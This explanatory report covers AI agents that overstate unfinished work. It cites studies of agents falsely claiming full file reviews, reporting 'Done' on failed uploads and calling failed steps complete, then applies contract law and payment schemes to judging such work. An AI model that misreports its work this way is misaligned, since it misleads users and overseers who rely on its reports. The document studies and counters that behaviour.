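Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. The extra misses came mostly from unread text, not from the false claims themselves. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%), though their users knew the review was incomplete. Their rate was higher partly because many of the admissions came from the proofs task,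 where the defects were hard to find.

In a further experiment with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues told six Claude and GPT models either to work alone or to use subagents, other agents that do part of the work and report back. With subagents, the share of runs in which the agent opened every file rose from 43% to 67.5%, and the share of planted defects that agents reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The increase came from the Claude models, since the GPT models' reports on incomplete reviews were already misleading more than 90% of the time. Misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs because fewer reviews were incomplete. Requiring subagents for a long review is worthwhile, but it doesn't make the final report trustworthy.

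These rates apply to long, demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough reading because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models.

### Whether an omission is as bad as a false claim

The 80.4% figure counts omissions and false claims together. The argument for treating them alike is that both can leave the user with the same false belief. In one run of the release task, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but an agent can compile code without reading it, and the agent had not opened 85 files. A company that took the statement as evidence of a full review would be as misled as if the agent had falsely claimed to have done one.

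If an agent skipped some of the 100 files it was asked to review and reports "I reviewed the software," the user can still ask whether it opened every file, whereas "I read all 100 files" appears to settle the question. A judge can weigh each report by what the user would have done differently with accurate information, then deduct more for the false claim because the user now has to recheck the agent's other statements.

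Keeping a report short is a weak excuse for an agent in OverclaimBench not to say what it left unread. The instructions asked agents to explain what they had covered, and in one run Claude Opus 5 disclosed in a single sentence that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line. The excuse is stronger when a user asks for a one-line answer, or when the task doesn't require the agent to read everything. An agent can competently look for security faults by searching for risky code, and a user who wanted only the main risks may not care which files it left unopened. Some of the omissions in OverclaimBench may be excusable for this reason, but even if all of them were, agents still made false claims in 35.9% of all runs.

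Even a two-sentence report should disclose any gap that would change what the user does next. For example, if an agent recommends releasing payments software but never read the code for refunds, it should say so.

### False claims in real software work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied reports from real projects. Their source was *SWE-chat*, a collection of about 6,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. The researchers looked for cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories:

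| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Overstated success** | 69.3% | An agent raised a search limit and told the user that all serious findings would now appear, but the page still requested only 100. |
| **Misreported observations** | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 outstanding tasks when there were ten. |
| **Faulty technical explanations** | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a lack of sound without isolating it from the others. |
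| **Misattributed evidence** | 8.3% | An agent reported that a new version of a service was healthy, based on a check of the old version. |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.

In one case of overstated success, an agent had to update a pull request (a proposed change to a shared project) that a contributor had submitted from a separate copy of the project. The agent combined the two versions of the code, ran 225 tests that all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded to the main project instead of the contributor's copy, so the pull request was unchanged. The user noticed because the page still showed conflicts between the two versions. A judge who checked only that the tests and upload had happened would have accepted the report.

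The 69.3% figure is a share of claims that users challenged and agents admitted, not a share of all reports. Users probably notice quickly when a feature doesn't work, but may never discover that a technical explanation was wrong. In a separate sample of 435 reports, Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.2%). They caution that this isn't a rate for the whole collection either. They couldn't settle every claim, and because they took one report per session, a report from a long session was less likely to enter the sample. The developers in *SWE-chat* had also chosen to publish their logs, and may not be typical.

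How often agents oversell their work varies widely between groups of users. In Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a judge model found overselling in 34.7% of the *SWE-chat* sessions it examined, but in only 5.7% of sessions from Transluce, the AI research organisation that ran the study. It rated 1.8% of the *SWE-chat* sessions and 0.1% of the Transluce sessions as severe, for example because an agent had falsely reported success on unreviewed code that was already in use.

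Newer models still report failed work as complete. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 software projects of five to 15 steps each, checking every step with tests mostly hidden from the agent. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported the step complete and named no shortcoming. Of all the steps reported this way, 57% failed, compared with 65% of steps overall, so the report was of little use to the user. Reports from Claude Opus 5.5 were more informative, as 26% of the steps it reported this way failed, compared with 43% of its steps overall.

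Many of these reports may have been honest mistakes. Zeng and colleagues compared reports with test results, not with the log, and found that agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. An agent that misread the instructions could write tests with the same misreading, pass them all, and sincerely report success. OverclaimBench avoids this ambiguity because an agent's own log records which files it opened.

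### How to check a report

A judge can check a report by working backwards from each claim to the evidence. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe software that links an agent's conclusion to the action behind it, the file that action produced, and any test of that file. A person can follow much the same steps by hand:

1. List each claim about what the agent did, checked or achieved, and make vague claims specific.
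2. Find the action in the log that supports each claim, and open the file or output that it produced.
3. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
4. Compare the report with the brief and the log, and list any gaps that the agent didn't disclose.

The judge should make vague claims specific before reading the log, for the same reason that users should write criteria before seeing the work. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The narrower claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March met a particular version of the approval policy. A single email without the required approval would contradict this claim.

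For the 600 supplier contracts, the check might look like this:

| Claim or gap | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| "The spreadsheet has a row for every contract." | The file has 600 rows, one for each contract. | Supported |
| "I read all 600 contracts." | The agent opened 560 files and had no other source for the rest. | Contradicted |
| "I checked the dates for accuracy." | The log contains no comparison, but the agent could have used text it had already read. | Unsupported |
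| The notice periods are missing. | The brief asked for them, and the agent didn't mention them. | Undisclosed gap |

The evidence has to support the agent's whole claim. One agent in the study by Yang and colleagues reported "All clean" after filtering the output of a program that checks code. The line it kept showed that the program had run, but not that it had found no errors. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent that submitted a return on a shopping site, received a success message forged as part of the test, and finished without checking the order. Its log supports the claim that it submitted the return, but not that the shop accepted it.

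Under the rules Transluce wrote for its judge model, a caveat counts as disclosure only if it names the specific gap. For example, "Let me know if anything looks wrong" doesn't disclose that the agent never ran the tests.

Undisclosed gaps are the hardest to find, because nothing in the report points to them. Transluce found that its judges had to read the entire log to detect them. A list fixed in advance makes the search easier, as *ClaimReceipt* (2026) argues for agent evaluations in general. The rubric and the folder of contracts can both serve as such lists. For example, a program can compare the folder's 600 filenames with the files the agent opened and print the 40 it did not open.

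A user without time to check every claim should start with those that the next decision depends on. Yang and colleagues suggest concentrating on claims that determine what people accept, deploy or build on. A wrong count of outstanding tasks may do little harm, but a false claim that a security fix is in use could leave a system exposed.

Judge models can do some of this work, but they need the log. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that judge models tend to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. Yang and colleagues built a judge called FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log, guided by their four categories. They tested it on 2,356 claims that they had already labelled:

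| Method | Unfaithful claims it found | Flagged claims that were unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **FaithDetector** | 87% | 91% |
| **The same model with a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims** | 60% | 79% |

The researchers acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector. Even if the reported figures are accurate, FaithDetector misses about one unfaithful claim in eight. It is useful for deciding what to check first, but a report with no flags could still contain a false claim.

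### A template for reporting partial work

A user can make a report easier to check by specifying its format in the brief. Five headings are enough for most unfinished tasks:

| Heading | What the agent should write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Done** | The finished parts and where to find them | "The renewal dates for 560 of the 600 contracts are in the spreadsheet." |
| **Not done** | Every missing part of the brief | "I didn't read the 40 contracts in the archive folder or enter any notice periods." |
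| **Not checked** | Work that may contain errors | "I haven't compared the dates with the contracts a second time." |
| **Why** | The cause of each gap | "The archive folder needs a password, and I overlooked the notice periods until I had run out of time." |
| **What remains** | The steps needed to finish | "Unlock and read the 40 contracts, add all the notice periods, and check the dates." |

The "not checked" heading matters most when the agent has tested only part of the work. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it froze when the user tried it. The researchers suggest that the agent instead report the successful test and say that it still has to check startup in the real program.

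The agent's reasons for not finishing need checking too. A missing password is a failure the agent couldn't control, but an agent that says it ran out of time may have stopped early. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. The log will usually show when the agent stopped and whether it tried to open the archive folder.

An agent can also fill in the template so cautiously that the report is useless. If it writes "some dates may be wrong" in every report, it makes no false claims, but the user can't tell which dates to check. Yang and colleagues warn that a developer who penalises only false claims will encourage agents to leave information out. They propose testing a scoring method on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one with too many caveats. All three should get the same score for the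 task, and the accurate one should get the best score for reporting. Nobody has tested whether training agents this way would make their reports more accurate without making them finish less work.

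## Deciding whether to accept, pay less for, return or reject unfinished work

After judging the result, the process and the report, the user must decide whether to accept the work, keep it but pay less, return it for completion, or reject it. Courts have made similar decisions for more than two centuries, mostly in disputes between builders and their customers. They rely mainly on *substantial performance*, the rule that a customer must pay for work that is complete except for minor defects, but can deduct the cost of those defects.

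### How English courts treat incomplete work

Under the traditional English rule, a person who agrees to do a whole job for a single sum earns nothing until the job is complete. Lawyers call such an agreement an *entire contract* and usually trace the rule to *Cutter v Powell* (1795). In that case, a sailor agreed to serve as second mate from Jamaica to Liverpool for 30 guineas. He died about seven weeks into the voyage, less than three weeks before the ship arrived, and his widow recovered no wages. According to the Law Reform Committee of South Australia's *Entire Contracts and the Rule in Cutter v Powell* (1986), courts applied the rule regardless of how much the customer had benefited or whether the missing part had harmed anyone.

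Under the doctrine of substantial performance, a customer must pay for work that is complete except for minor defects, less the cost of fixing them. In *Hoenig v Isaacs* (1952), a decorator had agreed to decorate and furnish a flat for £750. A bookcase and a wardrobe were faulty and would cost about £55 to put right, and the customer refused to pay the last £350. The Court of Appeal held that he owed the £350 less the £55, though one judge thought the case was close to the borderline. Lord Justice Denning said that a customer can withhold the whole price only for a breach that "goes to the root of the contract", such as abandoning the work half done. He added that this customer had moved in and used the furniture, including the faulty pieces, so the customer could no longer insist on perfect work as a condition of payment.

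*Bolton v Mahadeva* (1972) had the opposite outcome. Walter Bolton installed central heating for £560, but the house stayed cold, the system gave off fumes, and repairs would cost £174. According to isurv's *Bolton v Mahadeva*, the trial judge deducted the cost of repairs from the price. But the Court of Appeal awarded Bolton nothing. Lord Justice Sachs relied less on the amount of poor work than on the system's "general ineffectiveness" for its primary purpose.

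Lord Justice Balcombe (1990) applied the same rule to a family firm that had agreed to fit new windows and doors in a house for £5,850. The firm sent too few men, and for 15 of the 21 days one carpenter worked alone, starting each window before he had finished the last. The owners ordered the firm off the site. Both sides accepted that the job was 75% to 80% complete, but finishing and correcting it would cost £1,931.79. The firm received nothing and had to return the owners' £1,000 deposit and pay them £200 for nights when they had to stay in the insecure house. The other appeal judge regretted that the owners would get the job done for much less than the agreed price.

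In *Sumpter v Hedges* (1898), a builder ran out of money after doing £333 of work on a £565 contract for two houses and stables. The owner finished the buildings with materials the builder had left behind, and had to pay for those materials but not for the builder's labour. Lord Justice Collins reasoned that using someone's work implies a promise to pay for it only if the user could have refused it. The owner could have left the materials unused, but he couldn't refuse half-built houses already standing on his land.

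| Case | Price | Cost to fix or finish | Share of price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hoenig (decorating)** | £750 | £55 | 7% | Price less £55 |
| **Bolton (heating)** | £560 | £174 | 31% | Nothing |
| **Windows and doors** | £5,850 | £1,931.79 | 33% | Nothing |
| **Sumpter (houses)** | £565 | About £232, going by the value of the work done | 41% | Payment for materials only |

### Why no fixed percentage decides

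The courts have not set a percentage limit, although the table seems to suggest one between 7% and 31%. The trial judge in the windows case said there was "no hard and fast rule", and Balcombe quoted the test from *Bolton*, which depends on the nature of the defects as well as the cost of fixing them.

A large repair cost doesn't always mean the work has failed. In *Ruxley Electronics and Construction Ltd v Forsyth*, a customer ordered a swimming pool with a diving area 7 feet 6 inches deep and got one that was 6 feet deep. The shallower pool was still suitable for diving and had not lowered the value of the property, but the only way to correct the depth was to build a new pool for £21,560, more than the price of the original. The trial judge found this cost out of proportion to the benefit and awarded the customer £2,500 for his lost enjoyment. The Court of Appeal allowed him the full rebuilding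 cost, but the House of Lords restored the first judgment, according to the Estates Gazette.

A worker can also lose the whole payment over a small omission. In *Wiluszynski v Tower Hamlets* (1989), a council worker taking industrial action did all his duties except answering enquiries from councillors. He received no pay for that period, mainly because the council had told its staff beforehand that it would not accept partial work. A user can similarly make a small omission grounds for rejecting an agent's work by stating in the brief which criterion is essential.

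Legal writers disagree about how to describe this power. In a judgment summarised in isurv's *Holland Hannen & Cubitts v WHTSO*, Judge Newey said that "complete performance" of an entire contract means substantial performance. The legal scholar Guenter Treitel, quoted by the Law Reform Committee of South Australia, wrote that substantial performance does not apply where an obligation really is entire. On his view, a court must first decide whether the parties made full completion a condition of payment, whereas a court following Judge Newey would ask whether the shortfall was minor. The two approaches give the same answer for most unfinished work, but they could differ when a brief says that 39 items out of 40 will earn nothing.

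The cost of finishing can also differ from the share of the work left. In the windows case, a fifth to a quarter of the job remained, but the cost of finishing was a third of the price because somebody had to correct faulty work as well as add what was missing. An agent's unfinished spreadsheet can have the same problem if the completed rows contain errors.

Case law is clearer about extreme cases. Case Judgments' *a quick summary of dakin v lee 1916* quotes three situations in which a builder who departs from a lump-sum contract recovers nothing: the work has not benefited the owner, it is entirely different from the agreed work, or the builder has abandoned it. An agent that delivers a competent survey of the wrong industry has done entirely different work, even if the survey meets every formatting criterion.

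### The proposal to pay for any useful part

The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, criticised *Bolton* in 1983, arguing that a customer who keeps a benefit should pay for it unless the contract provides otherwise. The Law Reform Committee of South Australia says that under the Commission's draft law, the customer would pay the value of the completed part, capped at that part's share of the contract price, minus any loss caused by the failure to finish the work.

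The effect is easiest to see with symbols. Let P be the full price, V the value of the completed part after applying the cap, and C the cost of finishing. A customer who pays V and then spends C has lost V + C − P if that total is above the price. Deducting this loss from V leaves P − C, so if there are no other losses:

payment = the smaller of V and P − C

For the windows, 75% completion would cap V at £4,387.50, while P − C is £3,918.21. The firm could therefore have received up to £3,718.21 instead of nothing, after deducting £200 for the insecure nights.

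The proposal never became law. One of the commissioners, Brian Davenport, dissented because large contracts already provided for instalments, so the change would mainly affect householders and small builders. For a householder, refusing to pay anything may be the only effective way to make the builder come back. This argument is weaker for an agent, because the user can often start another run without anyone's cooperation. It still applies when only the supplier can finish the job, such as when the work depends on the supplier's own software.

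### American factors and the stricter rule for goods

Section 241 of the American *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* lists five factors for deciding whether a failure is material, meaning serious enough for the customer to withhold payment. Each can become a question about an agent's work:

| Factor | Question about the agent's work |
|---|---|
| **The benefit the customer loses** | Can the user still do what the work was for? |
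| **Whether money can make up for the loss** | Would a deduction pay somebody to finish the work? |
| **What the other side would forfeit** | How much would the supplier lose if it received nothing? |
| **The likelihood that the other side will correct the failure** | Would another run probably finish the work? |
| **Good faith and fair dealing** | Did the agent's report disclose the gap? |

The Restatement doesn't weight the factors or add them up. *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921), a New York case that predates it, shows why the amount a supplier would forfeit matters. A builder had installed a different brand of pipe from the one the contract specified, but the quality was the same. Replacing the pipe would have meant demolishing parts of a finished house. The court made the owner pay the balance and allowed a deduction only for the difference in value, which was close to zero. By the same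 reasoning, a user shouldn't withhold £100 because an agent used the wrong citation style in a report for internal use, even if reformatting it would cost £100.

American law also lets some people claim payment for part of a job they failed to finish. According to the Law Reform Committee of South Australia, they normally have to prove that the other side received a benefit worth more than its losses. A court may resolve uncertainty about the benefit's value against a claimant who committed a material breach. A buyer could treat an agent's unchecked work similarly. If the work's completion range is 55% to 85% because the agent didn't keep the log it was asked for, the buyer has a good reason to pay on the basis of 55%. The buyer doesn't have that reason if the criteria were impossible to check from the beginning.

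For goods, the United States has a stricter standard called the *perfect tender rule*, set out in section 2-601 of the Uniform Commercial Code. If goods differ from the contract in any respect, the buyer may reject them all, accept them all, or accept some commercial units and reject the rest. A buyer who ordered 100 blue chairs and received 98 blue and two green ones can refuse the whole delivery. The Code limits this right when the contract provides for delivery in instalments, and a seller may have a chance to replace the faulty goods.

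A seller can usually resell rejected chairs, but a decorator can't recover the labour spent on a customer's walls. Much of an agent's work falls between these cases. A custom report, for example, has little resale value but may have cost the supplier almost nothing to produce. Strict acceptance is easiest to justify when small errors make the whole delivery unusable, as when a payroll file has to match a bank's format exactly. It is harder to justify when the user could keep the sound parts by accepting them as separate units.

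### Repeating the service or reducing its price

Sections 54 to 56 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 give UK consumers two main remedies for a service that doesn't conform to the contract. One is to require *repeat performance*, which means the business must redo as much of the work as is needed to meet the contract. The business must do this at its own expense, within a reasonable time and without significant inconvenience to the consumer.

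If repeating the service is impossible, or the business doesn't do so on those terms, the consumer can claim a price reduction of up to the full price. If a court classed an AI agent as digital content instead of a service, the Act would provide similar remedies, including repair or replacement.

This order suits agents because a company whose agent omitted ten contracts usually wants reviews of those contracts more than a refund, and another run may produce them in minutes. But consumers don't legally have to let a business keep trying indefinitely. If a second run omits the same contracts, the user has good reason to ask for money back instead of a third attempt.

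### Four questions about an agent's work

The cases suggest looking at the purpose of the work before calculating what percentage is complete. A user who asked for a list of every product with a dangerous fault, so that a shop could stop selling them, can't rely on a list that covers three-quarters of the stock. The same partial list may be enough for a user who wanted it to decide which supplier to call first.

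The next consideration is how much time and money it would take to finish the task, including time to read the agent's work and correct its errors. If finishing would take more than starting again, the user should normally reject the result.

Whether the finished part can be used alone affects what the user should pay for. Seven company profiles are useful without the other three, and the user can choose to use them, as the owner in *Sumpter* chose to use the materials. The clinic whose agent stopped after nine of ten steps has to repair its broken booking system, so making the repair isn't a sign that it accepts the agent's work.

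The user should also ask whether the agent disclosed the gap. If it did, the user knows how much is missing and can reduce the payment to match or return that part. If not, the user has to check parts of the work that looked complete, and has reason to doubt other claims in the agent's report even when the completed work turns out to be sound.

### Where the comparison with contract law fails

Courts usually assume that the worker has spent time and money that nobody can recover. This assumption fails if rerunning an agent costs 50p. The missing part looks trivial because another run may supply it for almost nothing, which favours keeping the work. But the supplier also loses little if the work is rejected, which favours a strict standard. It is often sensible to try another run before arguing about payment.

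Even if rerunning a task is cheap, the user has to check the new work, which may contain the same mistake. A rerun can't undo a missed deadline or an email sent to the wrong customer. It may also do new damage if the first run left a live system half changed, because the brief no longer describes the system the second agent starts with.

Low finishing costs also don't entitle the supplier to keep money for work it never did. In *D.O. Ferguson and Associates v Sohl* (1992), a customer had paid £26,738.75 when the builder stopped, but the completed work was worth only £22,065.75. The customer then finished the job for less than the unpaid balance. Since the breach caused no financial loss, the trial judge awarded only £1 in damages, but also ordered the builder to return the £4,673 overpayment. A user who prepaid for 40 reviews and received 30 can similarly ask for a refund for the other ten,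 even if another agent can do them at very little cost.

A user who pays a monthly subscription may have no separate fee to reduce, so they mainly have to decide whether to use the result, let the agent try again, or take future work elsewhere. The legal cases help in deciding whether to use the result, because they consider purpose and cost. They don't show how much to trust the agent next time, which depends on how it did the work and what it reported.

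### Keeping three findings separate

The user should record three findings before choosing an outcome. The finding on the result covers what is usable, what is missing and what nobody has checked. The finding on the process covers whether the agent worked with reasonable care and whether there was a disqualifying breach. The finding on the report covers whether the agent described the work accurately, left out an important gap or overstated what it had done.

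| Decision | Result | Process | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | It meets every essential criterion, and any other gap is too small to affect its use. | There is no disqualifying breach. | Any error is too small to affect the user's decision. |
| **Keep and pay less** | The finished part is useful, and finishing costs less than starting again. | There is no disqualifying breach. | The user knows about the gaps, either from the report or from checking. |
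| **Return** | The agent can supply the missing part in time. | Another attempt is unlikely to do harm or repeat the fault. | The remaining work is clear. |
| **Reject** | It doesn't serve its purpose, and finishing costs at least as much as starting again. | A disqualifying breach is enough for rejection. | Checking the work costs so much that the user saves nothing by keeping it. |

Rejecting work after a disqualifying breach means refusing to approve or pay for it, but the user may still have to keep some of it. For example, if an agent gained access to private files without permission and then repaired a website, undoing the repair would benefit nobody.

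When the buyer has to set a reduced payment, a simple formula is:

payment = fee − cost to finish − cost of extra checks − cost of any damage

The payment can't fall below zero, though the buyer may have a separate claim for greater damage. The buyer can deduct only for extra checks that a careless process or misleading report made necessary. Every buyer checks some work, so charging the supplier for ordinary checking would be unfair. A court may not allow every deduction in the formula, so a buyer who wants to use it should put it in the contract.

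### A review of 40 contracts

Suppose a company pays a supplier £400 for an agent to review 40 contracts and list those with unusual liability clauses. Six of the contracts require a login that the agent doesn't have and never asks for. The agent opens 30 of the other 34 and skips four without giving a reason. It then delivers a list of seven contracts and reports that it reviewed all 40.

The agent covered 30 of the 40 contracts in the brief (75%) and 30 of the 34 it could reach (88%). The first figure describes the result, and the second helps to describe the process. Neither measures the quality of the reviews, because an agent can open a contract without reviewing it properly.

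A freelance reviewer would charge £9 per contract, so finishing the missing ten would cost £90, or 22.5% of the fee. That share is between those in *Hoenig* and *Bolton*, but the value of the unfinished work also depends on what the company needs it for. The company can begin renegotiating individual contracts with the seven on the list, but 30 reviews are not enough if it has to assure an investor that none of its contracts contains an unusual clause.

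Assume that the company wants to renegotiate. Because the report was false, it asks the freelancer to repeat ten of the 30 reviews, chosen at random, at a cost of £90. If all ten are sound, the company can say with 95% confidence that fewer than seven of the 30 are bad. The payment is then:

£400 − £90 to finish − £90 for extra checks = £220

If the sample contains several serious errors, the company may need the freelancer to redo all 30 reviews. Redoing those and completing the missing ten would cost £360, the same as having the freelancer review all 40 from the start. The agent's work would have saved nothing, so the company should reject it.

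The people involved can reach different verdicts on the original run:

- **The user**, a company lawyer, keeps the 30 reviews after the sample check and treats the other ten contracts as unread. The seven clauses on the list are useful, but a contract's absence from the list doesn't mean that it is safe.
- **The buyer**, the company's finance manager, pays £220 and doesn't accept the job as complete. If the agreement made full coverage a condition of payment, the manager may have grounds to pay nothing.
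- **The developer** records six failures to gain access, four unexplained omissions and one false report. The missing login was outside the agent's control, but its failure to ask for the login was not. The developer should not use this run as an example of success in training.

If the agent had opened the same 30 contracts but written, "I reviewed 30 contracts. Six need a login, and I didn't review the other four," the coverage figures would still be 75% and 88%, and finishing would still cost £90. The four omissions would still be a fault in the process. But the lawyer would know immediately which contracts were unread, and the company would have no special reason to pay for the sample check.

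| | The agent says it reviewed all 40 | The agent admits the gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Result** | 30 of 40 contracts covered | 30 of 40 contracts covered |
| **Process** | 30 of 34 reachable contracts covered | 30 of 34 reachable contracts covered |
| **Report** | Overclaiming | Admission |
| **Cost to finish** | £90 | £90 |
| **Cost of extra checks** | £90 | £0 |
| **Decision** | Keep and pay £220 | Return the missing ten |

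The company can supply the login and ask the agent to review the remaining ten contracts. The supplier earns the full £400 if the agent reviews them properly, and £310 if it can't. The supplier could argue for a deduction smaller than £90, because the company never provided the login and the four contracts the agent ignored account for only £36. This argument is stronger if the agent reported the missing login, since the company then had a chance to provide it.

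Admitting a gap doesn't show that the completed reviews are accurate, so the company should run its usual quality checks in both versions of the case.

Averaging the three scores wouldn't help the company choose between runs or decide what to do next, because very different runs can have nearly the same average. If the original run scores 0.75 for the result, 0.88 for the process and 0 for the report, its average is 0.54. An agent that reviewed only 12 contracts and said so would score 0.30, 0.35 and 1, for an average of 0.55. The original run contains much more usable work but needs more checking, while the second leaves most of the job undone but describes it accurately.

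### Paying for completion, milestones or effort

The payment scheme affects how the supplier designs and trains the agent, and therefore what kind of unfinished work the buyer receives. In the contract review, the main schemes would pay for 30 completed reviews as follows:

| Scheme | Payment if the agent admits the gap | Behaviour it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **All-or-nothing**, £400 for all 40 | £0 | Finishing, or claiming to have finished |
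| **Milestones**, £10 for each contract | £300 | Completing separate parts, especially easy ones |
| **Effort**, a rate for time or computing | The cost of the run | Continuing to work, whether or not it helps |

All-or-nothing payment suits work that is useless until it is complete, such as a booking. The buyer pays nothing for a failed attempt, but the supplier has to recover its cost from the successful ones. If each attempt costs £20 and four out of five succeed, the supplier needs to charge at least £25 for each success. The supplier also has a reason to accept only easy tasks and to abandon a difficult one as soon as success looks unlikely.

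The greater danger is the incentive to overclaim. A supplier that accurately reports completing 30 of the 40 contracts earns £0. Claiming all 40 earns an average of £400 × (1 − d), where d is the chance that the buyer detects the false report. Even with a 90% chance of detection, overclaiming earns an average of £40, unless the supplier also loses something else when caught, such as future business.

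Payment by completed task also depends on what counts as completion. In 2023, Intercom, a customer-service software company, began charging $0.99 per resolution for its AI agent Fin. Under its published definition, a conversation is resolved if the customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory, or leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for further help. The second condition is easy to apply, but it also covers customers who gave up. A business paying on these terms could contact a random sample of the customers who left this way to estimate how many were helped.

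Paying by milestone reduces the loss from one missing part. In *Williams v Roffey Bros & Nicholls (Contractors) Ltd* (Court of Appeal, 1989), a contractor promised a struggling carpenter an extra £10,300, payable at £575 for each flat he completed. He substantially completed eight more flats, and the court treated that as enough to earn the payments, less a deduction for defects. Even with payment divided by flat, the parties still needed the substantial performance test to decide when each flat was complete.

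A price per unit doesn't necessarily create separate milestones. The Law Reform Committee of South Australia discusses a 1928 case about a long fence priced at £37 a mile, in which the court still treated the contract as entire. A buyer who wants to pay for each contract review separately should say so and define a completed review. Otherwise the supplier can claim the fee for a review that is only one sentence long. Paying more for reviews of long or difficult contracts would also give the agent less reason to leave them until last.

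Paying for effort suits tasks where the agent owes only care and skill, such as a patent search, because a careful agent may find nothing. The supplier then has less reason to pretend that the search succeeded, but it gains from slow work and unnecessary steps. A spending limit reduces this problem, and the agent's log helps the buyer tell a thorough search from a merely expensive one.

Buyers can combine milestones with *retention*, money they hold back until the end. Building contracts often do this, and isurv notes that a contract can be entire for the retention money without being entire for the interim payments. The company could pay £8 for each of the 40 contracts reviewed and hold back £80 until it has checked the report. The supplier would receive the £80 if the report was accurate, even if the agent had not finished.

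An honest report on 30 reviews would then earn £240 + £80 = £320. A false report on all 40 would earn £400 if nobody noticed, or £240 if the company discovered the gap. The false report would pay better on average only if the chance of discovery was below 50%. If the company picked three of the 40 contracts at random and looked for them in the log, it would have a 59% chance of finding at least one that the agent never opened.
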